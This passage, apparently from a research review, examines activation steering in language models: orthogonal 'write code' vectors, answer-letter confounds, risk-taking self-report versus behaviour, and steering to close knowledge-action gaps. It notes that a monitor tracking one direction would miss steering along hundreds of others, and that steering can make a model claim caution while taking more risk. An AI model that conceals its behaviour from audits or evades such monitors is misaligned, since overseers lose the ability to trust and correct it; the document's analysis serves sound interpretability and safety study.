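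Their comparison of two ways to compute the vector has a similar weakness. For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet texts steered with each scored about the same (d = 0.19). The researchers take this as striking evidence that the two methods are equivalent. But if the first vector made the text much more positive, the second, which points partly the opposite way, should have made it more negative. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the cosine could equally have been +0.54.

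Some of the results count against equivalence. In a test with different kinds of prompts, adding w changed the truthfulness and agreeableness scores on ordinary prompts, with an effect size (d) of about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but greater variance would normally make d smaller, because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation.

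### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that make a model write code

A 2024 experiment found mutually perpendicular vectors that all produce the same behaviour. The researcher began with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat answer requests with code. An optimiser then searched for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that would reproduce the activations the first one caused at layer 16. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

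The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so there can be at most 2,048 such vectors. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python, and they also worked on prompts that the search had not used. Roughly the first 700 produced nearly the same next-token predictions as the original vector. After that, the vectors increasingly produced refusals or ordinary answers.

Hundreds of vectors orthogonal to v do exactly what v does. This is consistent with the results for random vectors, because these vectors were found by optimisation and a random draw would almost never produce one. They were also much longer, at about 20 instead of 7, and the ones that the researcher shrank to length 7 no longer produced code.

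One proposed explanation is that the model has a single true direction u for code, and that each vector combines a small component along u with a large component that doesn't affect later layers. The squared cosines between u and a set of perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1, so for 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or 0.035. A typical vector of length 20 then has a component of at most 0.7 along u, and at most 0.25 when shrunk to length 7. The original vector would have a component of 0.7 if its cosine with u were 0.1. The explanation fits all of these observations if 0.7 is enough to trigger code and 0.25 is not. It would also mean that most of the original vector doesn't affect later layers.

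A further prediction of this explanation failed. Averaging many of the vectors should keep the component along u and cancel much of the rest, so adding the average should still make the model produce code. Instead, the average of the first 20 led to an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first three made the model comply with a harmful request in plain prose. When the researcher multiplied the average of n vectors by √n, which restores the original length, the model produced code again. This suggests that the vector's overall length matters, not only the size of its component along u.

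The model may instead have several directions that lead to code, perhaps because combining code with many other features requires alternatives that don't interfere. Or the long vectors may push activations into states that ordinary text never produces and that later layers happen to turn into code. The search for equivalents of two other vectors, one for writing as an alien species and one for posing science problems, found far fewer close matches. This fits the first explanation if code is the more common feature, but the researcher proposed that explanation after seeing the result. Checking whether the vectors appear in the model's activations when it writes code normally would help decide between the two explanations.

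Given these experiments, it is misleading to call a vector "the direction for code" when the only evidence is that adding it produces code. A further criterion can single out one vector, such as the shortest one with a given effect on a given prompt, which the gradient gives for small pushes, or the difference of means for a given set of labelled examples. But these criteria can yield different vectors, and neither guarantees that the model uses the resulting direction to represent code.

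The choice of vector matters most for new prompts and for monitoring. Two vectors that have the same effect on every tested prompt can have different effects on a new one if later layers respond to the difference between them only on the new prompt. A monitor that measures activations along only one of 800 perpendicular vectors would not detect steering with any of the other 799.

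## What a steering direction stands for

A steering vector may represent something other than the concept it is named after. This seemed to be true of Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector, which made the model oppose users who were right. Premise 3 fails in such cases because adding the vector doesn't affect the later layers the way a real change in the information would.

Suppose a researcher builds an "expected" vector from multiple-choice questions about social behaviour, in which option C, on the third line, always means "expected". Steering with the vector makes the model choose C more often. At least five readings of the vector predict this result:

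- **The concept:** the model treats the behaviour in question as more expected.
- **The answer symbol:** the model is more inclined to write "C".
- **The answer's position:** the model favours whatever is on the third line.
- **The wording:** the model favours text that resembles the prompts behind the vector.
- **A general disposition:** the model becomes more approving of everything, which should also show in other tasks.

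### Reassigning the answer letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues separate the first three readings by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters mean, a method they call cross-encoding evaluation. Their main test uses pairs of social situations from NormBank, a collection in which situations are labelled taboo, normal or expected. The situations in each pair share a setting and a behaviour but differ in circumstances that change the label.

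The researchers always built their vectors with A meaning taboo, B meaning normal and C meaning expected. They recorded the activation just before the answer and averaged the differences between paired situations. This gave them three vectors: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. They added these about three quarters of the way through each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

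The vector from taboo to expected can be tested on a new question in which A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". If the vector represents the concept, adding it should raise the probability of A relative to B. If it represents the answer letter, adding it should raise the probability of C relative to A, even though A is now the answer the researchers want.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Gain along the original letters | Gain along the labels |
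|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Each figure is the change steering made to the gap between two answers' log probabilities, averaged over the models and the three vectors, minus the change from random vectors of the same length. A gain of 3 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 20. Under the example's new assignment (second row), steering strongly favoured the old letters and slightly lowered the score of the right label.

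The six assignments of labels to letters also allow a rough split of the original gain. Across all six, each label falls on each letter equally often, so a push toward certain letters cancels out of the average gain along the labels, and a push toward certain labels cancels out of the average gain along the letters. The average gain is 3.6 along the letters and 1.0 along the labels. These sum to 4.6, which matches the original gain of 4.63, as expected if the two pushes add. By this estimate, nearly four fifths of the apparent control over social judgement was control over letters.

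In this test each letter stayed on its own line, so an apparent effect on letters could still have been an effect on lines. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the meanings, the order of the lines and the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) independently, in 108 combinations. In every model, the effect depended more on the symbol's place in its series than on the line it was on. The vector that had promoted C also promoted Z and 3, though less strongly. In three of the models the effect also depended more on the symbol than on the label, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the label mattered more.

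A model that can't apply the new assignment could also use the old letters instead. To check this, the researchers kept only the pairs that each model answered correctly, without steering, under all six assignments. On these pairs, the gain was still larger for the symbols (1.46) than for the labels (1.03). Such failures therefore can't explain the whole result, but the vector also had a good deal of influence along the labels.

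### How the letters get into the vector

After a model has read the options, its activations just before answering encode both its judgement of the behaviour and the letter it is about to write, "C" for expected or "A" for taboo. The difference of means therefore captures both. When Gao and colleagues instead took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the effect along the letters fell by 98%.

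Depth also matters. The researchers gave the vectors the same length at four depths and measured the shift in the probability of one option over another.

| Depth in the model | Gain along the original letters | Gain along the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the models, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest score on the original questions would have picked the one 75% of the way through, where the effect on meaning had disappeared.

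Gao and colleagues looked for the part of the vector that carries the letters by calculating which changes in the activation most affect the answer letters' scores. These changes fit into at most 16 dimensions. The part of the vector inside those dimensions makes up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect along the letters, while the rest kept 1.0%.

The 96.3% is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the dimensions for their influence on the letters. The 15.4% is more informative, because the models have at least 3,584 dimensions and a random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in any 16 of them. Averaging over situations had concentrated the vector in the dimensions that influence the choice of letter. When that part was removed, the remainder followed the labels no better than before, so the removal did not isolate the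 concept either.

Other datasets gave different results. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed the letters more than the labels under all five new assignments when averaged over models, though Qwen's again followed the labels. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the meaning under all five. This may be because the pairs in this dataset compare different actions, which differ in much more than the answer the model is about to give. It may also be because the researchers steered at middle layers, where the NormBank vectors also followed meaning. The experiment changed both the type of pair and the layers, so it can't separate these explanations.

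A vector's effect on multiple-choice scores can also differ from its effect on what a model writes. Gao and colleagues applied Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors to two Llama 2 models. Three language models judged the written replies, after Gao and colleagues had checked these judges against human ratings. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but had no clear effect on refusals in writing (−0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made written replies more sycophantic (+1.11). Only the hallucination vector raised both the multiple-choice score and the score for written replies.

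### What a model reports about risk and what it does

A vector that passes the letter test might still represent only a way of talking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added the same vectors, at the same layers and strengths, while a model described itself and while it took risks. A vector for a general disposition to take risks should change both the model's self-descriptions and its risk-taking.

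They measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some lose money. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player decides how many times to pump a balloon that may burst. They measured self-description with two questionnaires, the BFI-44 on general personality and DOSPERT on willingness to take risks. They built vectors using nine methods from four families and tested them on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

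| Source of the vectors | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers measure effects in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors, and count an effect only if it exceeds 3.5. They used eight random vectors per model, so this unit is imprecise, but not by enough to obscure a difference between 0.4 and 42. Vectors from descriptions and profiles changed self-description in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and task, but changed behaviour in none. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 of their combinations. Raising the strength from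 0.5 to 8 did not make any additional family of vectors reliably change both behaviour and self-description.

Even the vector for one of the task instructions may carry a shortcut, "choose a large number", because that instruction continues "Flip as many cards as possible". Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for shortcuts of this kind, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed those components from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect did not exceed that of the random controls at any strength.

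Removing "large number" may also remove some of the risk-taking, because the riskier choice in both tasks is always the larger number. A version of the card task in which the model chooses how many cards to leave face down would separate risk-taking from large numbers, just as reassigning the letters separated C from "expected".

The own-choice vectors kept more of their effect, 74%, after the same removal. But they don't seem to represent a general disposition either, because a vector from one task kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other. The researchers built them by comparing card boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few. Such a vector could represent that a board is favourable rather than an appetite for risk.

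The description vectors may reproduce the effect of a written description quite faithfully, in which case the mistake is labelling them "risk-taking". When Kocielnik and colleagues put the same kinds of material into the prompt instead, the methods ranked in a similar order. A description of a bold person seems to change what these models say about themselves much more than how they play, whether it is given as text or as a vector.

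The vectors for behaviour and for self-description are also nearly perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them. With unit vectors B for behaviour and S for self-description, they steered along

(1 − β)B + βS or (1 − β)B − βS

after rescaling to a standard length, with β between 0.3 and 0.7. With the plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77%, and in 69–89% depending on the model. These counts ignore how far each one moved. Even so, steering could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk, which is a problem for anyone who audits a model by questioning it.

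### Strength and addition

The combined vectors worked because each part kept its own effect. We would expect this from two ideas that Hewitt quotes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Under "Composition as Addition", a model represents several features together by adding their vectors. Under "Intensity as Scaling", a stronger feature has a longer vector. If both hold, doubling a steering vector gives more of the same concept, and adding two vectors gives both concepts.

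Hewitt found counterexamples to both by training vectors with gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until steering with it produces the desired text. One direction steered a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, but only one task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, v₁ steered toward one task and v₂ toward another, but v₁ + v₂ steered toward an unrelated third task.

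Hewitt takes these results as evidence that models process directions in a highly non-linear way. However, competition between outputs can produce the same pattern even when every score changes linearly. Suppose the model does whatever scores highest, and an ordinary reply scores 0, task 1 scores 2α − 2, and task 2 scores 4α − 8.

| Strength α | Ordinary reply | Task 1 | Task 2 | What the model does |
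|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −6 | Ordinary reply |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Task 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 | Task 2 |

Adding two vectors can have the same effect. If v₁ raises the scores of three tasks by 3, 0 and 2, and v₂ raises them by 0, 3 and 2, then their sum raises them by 3, 3 and 4, and the model performs the third task. Competition between tasks can't explain why a task disappears if it could have appeared in the same text as the one that replaces it. Whatever the cause, testing a vector at one strength doesn't establish what it will do at another, and testing two vectors separately doesn't establish what they will do together.

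Geometry is another reason to doubt that steering strength is simply intensity. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, adding a vector both turns the activation toward the concept's direction and changes the activation's length, and steering methods differ mainly in how they combine the two. If an activation has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns it by 27 degrees and lengthens it to 11.2. Adding a vector ten times as long turns it by 79 degrees, only about three times as far, and lengthens it to 51.

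### Whether trained vectors are a fair test

Gradient descent can choose thousands of numbers freely, so it may find vectors that affect the later layers in ways that ordinary text never does. If so, Hewitt's vectors would be little evidence of which features a model uses. The post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* gives some support to this objection, since those vectors are probably not all the model's own representations of code.

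Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are less natural than averages of activations, and rejects it because averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too. Trained vectors also steer better while preserving the text's quality. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

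For the other side, Hewitt cites a 2026 post by Africa, which explains why the difference of means should work, partly by appealing to its naturalness. Premise 3 suggests one way to make "naturalness" precise. At strength 1, a difference of means is by construction the average change that real inputs produce at that layer, which a trained vector need not be. But this holds only on average, so adding the vector to a single activation can still give a state that no input would produce. At larger strengths, even the average steered activation falls outside the range of real examples.

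The experiments on risk-taking give this side some support. Most of those vectors were differences of means, and each family changed the same output across a sixteenfold range of strengths. Hewitt's results show only that some directions change meaning with strength, and Hewitt grants that others may behave linearly. Trained vectors steer better, but that is a weak reply here, because a vector can steer very effectively without corresponding to anything the model normally represents.

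How a steering vector is built may matter less for some behaviours. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors built in different ways act through interchangeable circuits and keep most of their effect when 90–99% of their entries are removed.

Even if a steering vector is natural, that does not show what it means. Gao and colleagues' NormBank vectors are about as natural as steering vectors get, because they are differences between the means of real activations from situations matched on setting and behaviour. Yet they mostly encoded the letter the model was about to write, since that letter also changed when a situation changed from taboo to expected.

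### What to vary while the vector stays fixed

To test what a steering direction stands for, researchers need a case in which the proposed concept and a rival explanation predict different answers. They have to keep the vector, layer, token and strength the same, because retuning them for each new format tests a different intervention.

| Rival reading | What to change | Result that favours the rival |
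|---|---|---|
| Answer symbol | Which symbol stands for which answer | The old symbol gains, whatever it now means |
| Answer's position | The order of the options | The old line gains |
| Wording or quantity | The phrasing, or whether the larger number is the riskier choice | The larger number gains even when it is the cautious choice |
| One task's policy | The task | The effect disappears in a new task that involves the same concept |
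| A way of talking | Whether the model describes itself or acts | Only the description changes |
| Multiple-choice format | Whether the model picks an option or writes freely | Only the choice of option changes |

Each new format needs its own random vectors as controls, because some formats can make a model easier to disturb. It also needs a check that the unsteered model can handle the format. To test a hazard vector for triage, one could ask "Is this an emergency?" and then "Is it safe for this patient to wait?" A vector that represents danger should push the first answer toward "yes" and the second toward "no", while one that represents agreement would push both toward "yes".

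## Steering a model to give an answer it encodes but does not state

In the triage study, a probe separates dangerous messages from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model flags fewer than half of the dangerous ones. Researchers use the term "knowledge-action gap" for this kind of difference between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model outputs. If steering could close such gaps, people could correct a model's mistakes without retraining it.

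A probe cannot show that a model knows an answer, because the probe learns from labels that people supply and the model may never have worked out the answer itself.

### Counting corrections and disruptions

Steering can lower a model's accuracy even if it corrects 40% of the model's mistakes and disrupts only 10% of its right answers. If the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, steering corrects 40 answers but disrupts 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

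| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (900) | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong before (100) | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If c is the share of wrong answers that steering corrects and d is the share of right answers that it disrupts, then

change in right answers = c × (wrong answers) − d × (right answers)

Steering therefore raises accuracy only if c/d is greater than the ratio of right to wrong answers. Here c/d is 4 and the ratio is 9, so steering lowers accuracy. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the ratio is 1, and the same two rates would raise accuracy to 65%.

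In a detection task such as triage, results on harmless cases matter too, because if a steering vector made the model flag every case, the model's only errors would be false alarms.

### What followed inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention doubled Alpaca's combined score for truthful and informative answers, which raised hopes that steering could close the gap between what a model encodes and what it states. Later results are more mixed. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) cites work by Roy and colleagues in which interventions of this kind failed to correct hallucinations that probes could detect.

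Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested the related CAA method on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. CAA raised the accuracy of five newer models by 2.0 to 12.1 points. A probe trained to pick the right option was 14 to 29 points more accurate than the unsteered models, so CAA closed 11% to 42% of that gap.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

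Basu and colleagues tested four methods on their 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of these, of which 132 described hazards such as drug interactions and overdoses. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, and only 12 of them described hazards. The models replied in free text. A program counted a reply as flagging a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

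The first method used Steerling 8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers set the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. The other methods used Qwen 2.5 7B, and one of them raised 20 hazard-related sparse autoencoder features to the levels typical of hazards the model had flagged.

The remaining two methods, which the researchers call activation patching and truthfulness separator vector steering, are nearly the same. Both steer with the difference between the mean activations for flagged and missed hazards, rescaled to length 1, but one does so at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

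| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost | Net | Random control (corrected, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | 26, 29 |
| Concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 | none |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | none |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | none |
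| Layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 7, 7 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 5 | not given | not given | +10 | 3, 9 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | none |

Basu and colleagues describe setting the hazard concepts to zero as the best of their main settings for Steerling. But turning these concepts off is an odd way to make a model notice hazards, and turning off random concepts corrected more misses. The hazard concepts probably have little effect on this model's replies, since 99.92% of their values were below 0.01 before steering.

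Steering with the autoencoder's features changed no outputs, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating for the edit. However, the method also replaces the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which noticeably changed GPT-2's predictions in earlier work. A complete lack of change, even with random features, could also mean that the edit never reached the later layers. The autoencoder was probably poor too, since the researchers trained it on only these 400 cases and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token.

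The layer 23 vector is the best evidence that steering helped. At strength 5 it had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random vector had a net loss of 6. At strength 10 it helped in 19 cases and harmed 4, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. That calculation overstates the evidence because the researchers built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. The net gain was still rising at the highest strength they tried, so a higher strength might have corrected more cases.

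The paper doesn't report how steering affected false alarms. The unsteered model wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless messages, and adding a vector that points toward "flagged" could easily increase that number. Fifteen new false alarms would cancel the net gain in accuracy, although missing an emergency is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

### How large the triage gap is

Basu and colleagues put the gap between the probe and the model at 53 percentage points by subtracting the 45.1% of hazards that the model flagged from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but these two numbers measure different things. The probe classified 96.3% of all 400 cases correctly and the model 70.3%, a gap of 26 points.

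Part of the gap arises because the parser that counted replies missed recommendations in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better parser showed that the model had flagged 105 hazards (73%) instead of 65. The researchers argue that the parser affects steered and unsteered replies equally, so it doesn't bias the estimated effect of steering. But the steering vector came from comparing missed with flagged cases, and about half of the hazards labelled as missed had actually been flagged. The vector may therefore partly encode the difference between two ways of recommending a doctor, and some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of phrasing.

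The probe's score is also hard to interpret. Hazards make up 66% of the physician's cases but only 6% of the real messages. A classifier that detected only which set a message came from would have an AUROC of 0.83 and classify 80% of all messages correctly, more than the model does. The probe does much better, but its published scores combine the two sets, so they don't show how well it detects hazards within each one. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, where activations mostly reflect individual words, so much of its success may come from learning which words tend to accompany the label "hazard".

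### Choosing among listed answers

Steering can close much more of the gap when the model only has to pick from a list. Park and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model would choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation that gives the second probe the same scores as the first. With a single score per probe, the formula is

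h' = h + [(w_k·h − w_p·h) / (w_p·w_p)] w_p

Here w_k holds the weights of the probe for the right answer, and w_p holds those of the probe for the model's choice. Suppose a positive score means option A, with w_k = (0, 1), w_p = (1, 0) and activation h = (−2, 3). The model is about to choose B, but the probe for the right answer favours A. KAPPA changes the activation to (3, 3), so both scores favour A. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this change depends on the question.

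The table gives accuracy in per cent when KAPPA steers six layers. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, in this case about age, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | No steering | CAA | KAPPA | Probe's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
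| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ | 83.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

On TruthfulQA, KAPPA closed 86% of the gap in Llama but only 25% in Qwen. The main comparison does not include steering along random directions, but a random push carries no information about which option is right, so it is unlikely to explain a gain of 17 points. Someone who only wants the right option would usually do at least as well by using the probe's answer instead of the model's.

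Whether the probe reads the model's knowledge is less clear. For about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined from the text. Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38–51%. But a probe can learn from its training labels that this option is often correct, even if the model doesn't encode that a particular question is unanswerable. On four of the five factual-knowledge benchmarks, the probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the model. Probes trained on one benchmark also often worked poorly on another.

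Most of KAPPA's benefit disappeared when Qwen wrote its own answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed on BBQ (89.7% to 89.9%) and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

Park and colleagues argue that KAPPA does more than raise the scores of the answer symbols, because the directions it pushes along are 65 to 70 degrees from the ones that set those scores. But at those angles, about 12–18% of a vector's squared length still lies along the score-setting directions. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 15.4% of a vector's squared length carried nearly all of its effect on answer letters.

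### Repairing a lost pairing

In *Legible Failures*, the prompt contains the information the model needs. It has six nouns, each paired with a task, then 256 tokens of distracting text that resembles code, and then a question about which task belongs to one of the nouns. Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new pairs for every trial, so a model could not answer from memorised facts.

Researchers trained a probe to decode the right task. If the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the activation in the direction that runs from the average activation for the model's task to the average for the probe's task. The push was half as long as the activation. If the two answers agreed, they left the activation unchanged.

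| Model | Accuracy before and after (%) | Errors repaired (%) | Right answers kept (%) | Errors repaired by a random direction (%) | Errors repaired when steering toward the true answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3 → 75.2 | 67 | 93 | 8 | 94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.7 → 76.0 | 63 | 89 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 → 47.2 | 29 | 79 | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32.0 → 41.5 | 31 | 64 | 5 | 94 |
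| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 24.7 → 28.7 | 10 | 86 | 2 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.0 → 89.7 | 52 | 94 | 18 | 100 |

Accuracy rose with steering in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering corrected more than half of the errors and kept 94% of the right answers, but accuracy rose by less than one point because there were so few errors to correct.

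The last column helps explain the failures. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steering toward the true answer repaired 94% of errors, so the main problem was that the probe often gave the wrong target. In DeepSeek Coder, even steering toward the true answer repaired only 18%, so steering gave little control over the answer.

The method also depends on tuning. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new code and a fixed layer, steering repaired at most 18.9% of errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. A readable answer isn't always available either. On a version with eight pairs, the probe found the right task in 29% of the median model's errors, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks.

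### How repair changes during training

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied the same kind of steering to saved versions of Pythia from different points in its training. For Pythia 1.4B, they counted how many errors steering repaired with each of three targets.

| Training step | Errors | Repaired, true answer as target | Repaired, probe's answer as target | Repaired, random direction |
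|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, the right target hardly ever worked. By step 8,000, it repaired 80% of errors, while the probe's target repaired 19%. The two interventions differ only when the probe is wrong, so the difference of 183 repairs means that the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors. By the end of training, the difference had fallen to 67. Unless many of the 174 repairs made with the probe's target happened by accident, the probe was by then right on more than half of the errors.

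Better targets therefore seem to explain at least some of the improvement after step 8,000. The saved data don't include the target for each trial, so Ravulapalli and Chadha can't calculate how much they explain. In Pythia 6.9B, steering toward the true answer also became much more effective between steps 8,000 and 143,000.

Steering repaired some errors but did not always raise overall accuracy. When the researchers steered every test question on which the probe disagreed with the model, accuracy at training step 8,000 was lower than without steering, falling from 25.5% to 23.8% in Pythia 1.4B and from 20.1% to 19.0% in Pythia 6.9B. At the end of training, the same procedure raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% in the 1.4B model and from 32.1% to 59.7% in the 6.9B model.

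### Why decoding on errors does not prove that information was lost

These repairs do not prove that the model works out the right answer and then discards it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation equal Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2.

| Right answer | Final activation | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
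|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

A probe on the activation is right whenever the model errs, but a probe on the model's scores would be too, because the score for answer 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model errs because its scores are biased against answer 1, not because they have lost information. Testing a probe only on the model's errors also guarantees an apparent gap between the two, because the model's accuracy on those cases is zero by definition.

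A fairer test compares a probe trained on the activations with one trained on the model's answer scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia 1.4B. The activation probe was right on 14.0% of them and the score probe on 18.1%. Neither these accuracies nor a finer comparison of the probes' probabilities showed a clear difference. With only 20 training examples per answer, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

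The triage gap is open to the same objection. The model's probability of recommending urgent care might separate hazards from harmless messages quite well, even when the reply does not recommend it. Testing this would require comparing that probability's AUROC with the probe's.

### Steering the kind of response

Steering is also used to change whether a model answers at all. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models questions with five retrieved documents that contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. They replaced the real answers with invented ones, so the models had to rely on the documents. Probes distinguished the three situations with up to 91% accuracy. In most models, prompts telling the model to refuse or report a conflict did little better than chance.

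The researchers then added "refuse minus answer" and "conflict minus answer" vectors on 40 questions without an answer in the documents and 40 with conflicting answers. Steering gave partial control and worked best at the output of the MLPs in middle and late layers, although the information was usually easiest to probe in the residual stream. Llama 3.2 3B and the smallest Falcon model always gave an answer, with or without steering.

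This test can't measure whether steering disrupts answers to answerable questions, because it included none. A vector that made a model refuse everything would score perfectly on the 40 questions without an answer. This is a realistic risk, since the larger models in the study already tended to refuse answerable questions when the prompt allowed refusal. Replacing whole activations gave seemingly stronger results, but they were measured mainly by what probes could decode at later layers. Those results show that the information spreads through the model, which is weaker evidence of control than a change in what the model writes.

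Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, steered whether a model calls a tool, such as a search engine, and measured unwanted effects. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a probe for whether a request needed a tool had an AUROC of 0.9996, compared with about 0.50 for shuffled labels. Yet they report that the model made no call in over 80% of such cases. Their method adds a steering vector when the probe is confident that the request needs a tool, subtracts it when the probe is confident that it doesn't, and otherwise does nothing.

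The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary calls, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. The rate of unnecessary calls fell from 15% to 5%, so the method did more than push the model toward calling tools. The steering vector raised the scores of the tokens that begin a call by 0.84 and its negative lowered them by 0.94, while random vectors barely changed them (−0.05). An F1 of 0.50 is still far below what the probe's near-perfect AUROC would allow.

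Finer choices are harder to control. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the ToolBench benchmark, a single steering intervention could make a model switch to a tool from a different domain, but never to another tool in the same domain.

### Steering toward correct code

Correctness is a much vaguer steering target than a particular option or tool. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests this target on diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising a masked sequence instead of working from left to right. Steering could therefore affect the program while the model can still change most of it.

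The direction is the difference between the mean activations for programs that passed their tests and for programs that failed. Across six models, it ranked passing programs above failing ones for the same problem with a peak AUROC between 0.68 and 0.82. It also detected small changes, such as replacing "<" with "<=", so it measures more than general coding style.

| Steering in DiffuCoder 7B | Programs that passed (%) |
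|---|---|
| None | 43.3 |
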